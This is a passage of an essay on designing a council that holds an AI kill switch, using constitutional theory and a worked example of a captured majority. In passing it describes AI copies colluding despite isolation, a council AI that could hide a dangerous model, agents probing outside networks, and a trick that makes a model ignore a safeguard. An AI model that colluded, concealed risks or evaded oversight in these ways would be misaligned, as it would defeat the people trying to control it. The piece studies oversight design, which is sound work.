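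Suber counts 47 American states that have amended their constitutions' amendment clauses. No court has struck down any of these changes, and no losing party has raised the paradox of self-amendment. Suber thinks the paradox is real but that law can tolerate it, because law is whatever people accept as law. A custodian therefore can't rely on logic to protect its amendment clause. If four of five members can amend the charter, they can lower the requirement to three, and any three members can then rewrite everything else.

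Suber also borrows Hart's distinction between two kinds of unlimited power. A "self-embracing" power can permanently limit or abolish itself, whereas a "continuing" power can do anything except that. If a council's power to halt systems were self-embracing, a captured majority could promise never to halt a favoured company's models, and later councils could not undo the promise. If the power is continuing, developers can't rely on any promise of restraint the council makes by itself. The continuing kind seems safer for a kill switch, provided the restraints are in a charter the council can't amend alone.

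### Guards in a circle

Even if the charter legally binds the council, somebody has to enforce it, and somebody else has to watch the enforcer. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, and answering him seems to require an endless series of guardians. The economist Leonid Hurwicz argued in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), that the series can end.

Hurwicz first argues that good rules don't enforce themselves. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only his own move. Hurwicz says people who infer from this that nobody will break the rules have considered only legal moves. The "true game" also includes illegal moves, such as bribery, and enforcement succeeds only if those are less attractive than legal ones. He adds that a normally law-abiding player may have no reason to stay honest if everyone else is cheating.

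His best-known answer to Juvenal is a circle of three guards. Guard 1 looks after the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. The arrangement works provided that each guard's watching makes the guard being watched behave truthfully.

That condition is hard to meet. Guard 1 could share the treasure with the other two, leaving nobody to object. Or guard 1 could threaten guard 3, who has power over guard 2, until guard 3 punishes guard 2 for being too strict. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials eventually broke up the scheme with a sting operation, which also advanced their careers.

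Hurwicz uses this case to argue that self-interest can keep guardians honest when somebody gains by exposing a crime. Self-interest would protect a kill switch less well, because the bribes could be very large. Suppose a council member would lose $20 million in fines and future earnings if she were caught selling her vote. She should expect to lose money on a $5 million bribe if the chance of being caught is above 25 per cent. But a company that would make $1 billion from a rival's shutdown could offer her $100 million, and she would profit even if she were certain to be caught. Prison would deter some people, but the custodian also needs members who would refuse a bribe of any size.

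Hurwicz uses the term "intervenors" for people who have enough power or public respect to stop others' corruption and whose principles keep them from joining in. He thinks they exist, though they may be rare. He also puts voters above all other guardians, since they can dismiss officials who fail to supervise their staff. The internet groups that can remove ICANN's board have a similar role. Some rules need no guardian because a physical device enforces them, such as the spikes in a parking lot that puncture the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. The closest equivalent for AI is a key that physically can only stop a system.

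### Ulysses and his crew

The custodian also needs a reason to accept these limits. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Many writers have seen constitutions as a similar way for a society to protect itself against its own predictable mistakes.

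Elster had become much more doubtful by 2000, when he published *Ulysses Unbound*. He had decided it was misleading to treat a society as one large person who can tie his own hands. His mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. People who write constitutions are often restraining their opponents and successors.

The founders of an AI custodian would mostly be binding future members they will never meet. This is still worth doing, because anyone trying to capture the custodian would try to appoint or influence those members. But the future members will have had no part in the original agreement and may feel little loyalty to it.

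A custodian can also have a selfish reason to accept limits. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* gives the example of governments that credibly commit to repaying their debts and can then borrow at lower interest rates. Developers would likewise be more willing to hand a key to a custodian that can't easily abuse it.

A custodian needs other people to hold it to its rules, and they must be people whom anyone who captures the custodian can't influence. Ulysses relied on his sailors in this way. They tied him up, and he had told them to pull the ropes tighter if he begged for release. They had wax in their ears, so the song didn't affect them.

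A rule that nobody can undo is dangerous because people who capture an institution can entrench a bad rule as firmly as its founders can entrench a good one. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza's remark that Persian kings could not repeal their established laws. Spinoza refers to the biblical story in which King Darius's officials, who want to destroy Daniel, persuade the king to forbid anyone to petition any god or man except him for thirty days. Darius then tries to save Daniel, but he can't change the law and has to send him to the lions.

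### Restraints on a council, and how they fail

A custodian that can only stop systems is much less dangerous than one that can also give other orders. Engineers can help by making a key that can end programs but can't alter a model. This limit fails when the council bargains over the restart. It might offer to lift a halt once the developer hires a particular auditor or drops a particular customer, which amounts to giving an order its charter forbids. The US government obtained commitments from Anthropic in much this way during the halt of June 2026.

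Time limits are weak if the person who imposed a measure can also renew it. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Requiring another body's approval for each extension would help, but the custodian could let a halt end and immediately order a new one. Similarly, the US government ordered a new suspension of deepwater drilling after a court blocked the first.

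Requiring an outsider's consent can protect a charter from amendment, but only if the requirement covers every route to the same result. Article V of the US Constitution provides that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. It doesn't explicitly protect that provision, so one amendment could arguably delete it and a second could take away a state's equal vote. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes provisions that also forbid their own amendment, which would close this gap.

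South Africa's government got around a constitutional safeguard in the 1950s because nothing stopped it from changing who voted and who judged. The South Africa Act of 1909 protected the voting rights of Coloured people (the official term for people of mixed race) in the Cape. Changing those rights required a two-thirds majority of both houses of parliament sitting together. In 1951 parliament removed Coloured voters from the common electoral roll by ordinary majorities, and the highest court struck the law down. Parliament then declared itself a court with power to overrule the judges, and the judges struck that down too. In 1955 the government enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and the court to 11 judges. It got its two-thirds majority the next year, and the enlarged court upheld the result.

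Whoever gives consent should also have no financial stake in the decision. The votes that can end Anthropic's trust are weak in this respect because the voters can have such a stake. A compulsory delay gives opponents time to organise and may outlast a captured majority, but it also makes it slower to fix a clause that turns out to be dangerous.

Fixed terms protect members from dismissal, and non-renewable terms mean they don't have to please anyone to be reappointed. Staggering the terms helps even more. If one seat on a council of five falls vacant each year, somebody who gains control of every appointment still needs at least two years to fill three seats, but could do it in a day if all the terms ended together.

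Empty seats can paralyse a custodian even if nobody is dismissed. The World Trade Organization's appeals court had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments, and by mid-December 2019 only one member was left. A charter could let members stay until their successors arrive, but then a captured member's allies could keep him in office by blocking his successor.

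Published reasons make it harder to hide a bad decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that decision-makers record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether anyone could still undo the decision. Decision-makers would create the record before acting and add the outcome later. They could keep some of its content secret for a stated time, but never its existence. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a record can fail if the decision-maker adds the objections afterwards, when the objections can no longer change anything.

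Recording inaction is harder, because a council that ignores a warning may never formally decide to ignore it. A deadline for answering each warning would force a decision. But if hundreds of vague warnings arrive each week, the council will probably answer them all with the same paragraph.

Outside review depends on who has final authority to decide what the charter means. Hobbes warned that a clever interpreter can give a law a meaning its author never intended, "by which means the interpreter becomes the legislator". A council that interprets its own charter can therefore change it without a vote. Having a review panel interpret the charter instead restrains the council, but it also gives the panel a power that somebody might want to capture.

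### The custodian's own AI

The custodian of an AI kill switch will almost certainly use AI itself, since people can't read the logs of thousands of agents quickly enough to act on them. Its AI systems would sort warnings, test models and perhaps draft orders for people to sign, and they would have access to several developers' confidential records. A hacked or misbehaving system could invent a reason to halt a safe model or conceal a dangerous one.

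*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and companies, with checks and balances among all four. It bases this on the systems' influence and doesn't attribute personhood to them. This approach is useful here because rules about members' terms and conflicts of interest don't affect software that decides which warnings the members see.

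If the custodian holds the only key to its own AI, then, as with Hobbes's sovereign, no one can hold it to the rules it enforces. It could exempt a system it had come to depend on, just as a company might. An outsider, such as a court officer or a custodian in another country, should therefore hold a second key that can stop the custodian's AI without revealing the confidential records.

Two custodians that hold each other's keys might quietly agree never to use them. An attacker who captured the outsider holding the key to the custodian's AI could shut down the custodian's monitoring just before releasing a dangerous system. The custodian would need staff who can work without the AI for a few days and a replacement system ready to start.

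The custodian should also avoid depending on a single AI supplier. If it did, halting that developer's models might disable its own tools, and the developer could threaten to cut it off. The council, its reviewers and the outside key-holder should each use a different model. A flaw in a shared model could mislead all three, effectively leaving one guard in Hurwicz's circle. Copies of the same model might even cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 even though the company meant to isolate them.

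### A short charter and a captured majority

Suppose a council of five holds a key that works on several developers' systems, and a separate panel of three reviews its decisions. Its charter has seven clauses:

1. The council may order a developer to halt an AI system, and may give no other order. It may make a restart depend only on removing the danger named in the order.
2. Three members can order a halt of up to 72 hours. Only the review panel can extend it. The council may not halt a system twice on the same evidence.
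3. Each member serves a single five-year term, and one seat falls vacant each year. Five different bodies each fill one seat.
4. The council must publish its reasons within a day of ordering a halt, and within 14 days of refusing to act on a warning.
5. Anyone affected can ask the panel to cancel a halt. An order that breaks this charter is void, and operators must ignore it.
6. A change to any clause, including this one, needs four members' votes, the panel's consent and a wait of 180 days.
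7. A custodian in another country holds a key to every AI system the council uses.

A company has gained control of three members. It wants its rival, Alder, out of business for the six weeks when a large group of hospitals is choosing an AI supplier.

The three members first order Alder to withdraw its model permanently. The cloud company's software rejects the order because it has no end date. This enforces clauses 2 and 5 without anyone having to go to court.

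They then order a 72-hour halt, citing a trick that gets Alder's model to ignore one of its safeguards. The evidence is thin, but the order has three signatures and an end date, so the cloud company obeys. If Alder earns $30 million a day from the model, it loses up to $90 million. The panel can cancel the halt, but it needs at least a day to meet and hear both sides. The charter can't prevent this first wrongful stop without delaying justified ones.

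The panel refuses to extend the halt, so the majority changes a few words in the trick, calls the result new evidence and orders another halt. Fourteen such halts in a row would cover the six weeks. The ban on using the same evidence twice doesn't prevent this, because software can't judge whether evidence is new, and each halt is nearly over before the panel can rule on it. A better clause would limit halts of any one system to 72 hours in total in any 90 days unless the panel agreed to more. The cloud company's software could count the hours, and a captured majority could then impose only about 12 days of halts a year.

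Next, the three members try to amend the charter. They win over a fourth member, but the panel refuses its consent, so clause 6 blocks the amendment. They can't weaken clause 6 first, because it also applies to changes to itself. Clause 3 also works against them, since one of the three may have to leave within a year and the company would need to capture the replacement.

They then use the South African method. No clause covers the panel's size or who appoints its members, so the council passes an ordinary resolution that enlarges the panel from three members to seven and fills the four new places itself. The new panel extends the halt on Alder and consents to whatever amendments the council wants. The council thus gets around clause 6 without anyone breaking it. The founders should have put the panel's size and method of appointment in the charter, and given the power of appointment to bodies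 that don't also choose council members.

The majority also tells its staff to test Alder's models much more severely than those of the company that controls the majority. Clause 7 doesn't help, because the council's AI is doing what its users asked, and the foreign custodian sees no reason to stop it. The panel would be more likely to notice the bias if it could see the settings for each test and repeat a sample of the tests with a different model.

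Finally, an employee of the controlling company warns the council that the company's agents are probing outside networks. The three members vote against a halt. Clause 4 requires them to publish a reason within 14 days, and they write that the evidence is insufficient. Fourteen days is too long if the agents are already spreading. The employee goes to the panel, but under clause 5 the panel can only cancel a halt, not order one.

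This is the charter's worst failure, and no definition of a void order would repair it, because the problem is that the council never gave an order. Preventing a missed stop requires giving somebody else the power to order one. The charter could let the panel order its own 72-hour halt as soon as the council refused a warning or failed to answer within an hour. That would give anyone trying to capture the system a second body worth controlling, and it would probably cause more wrongful stops.
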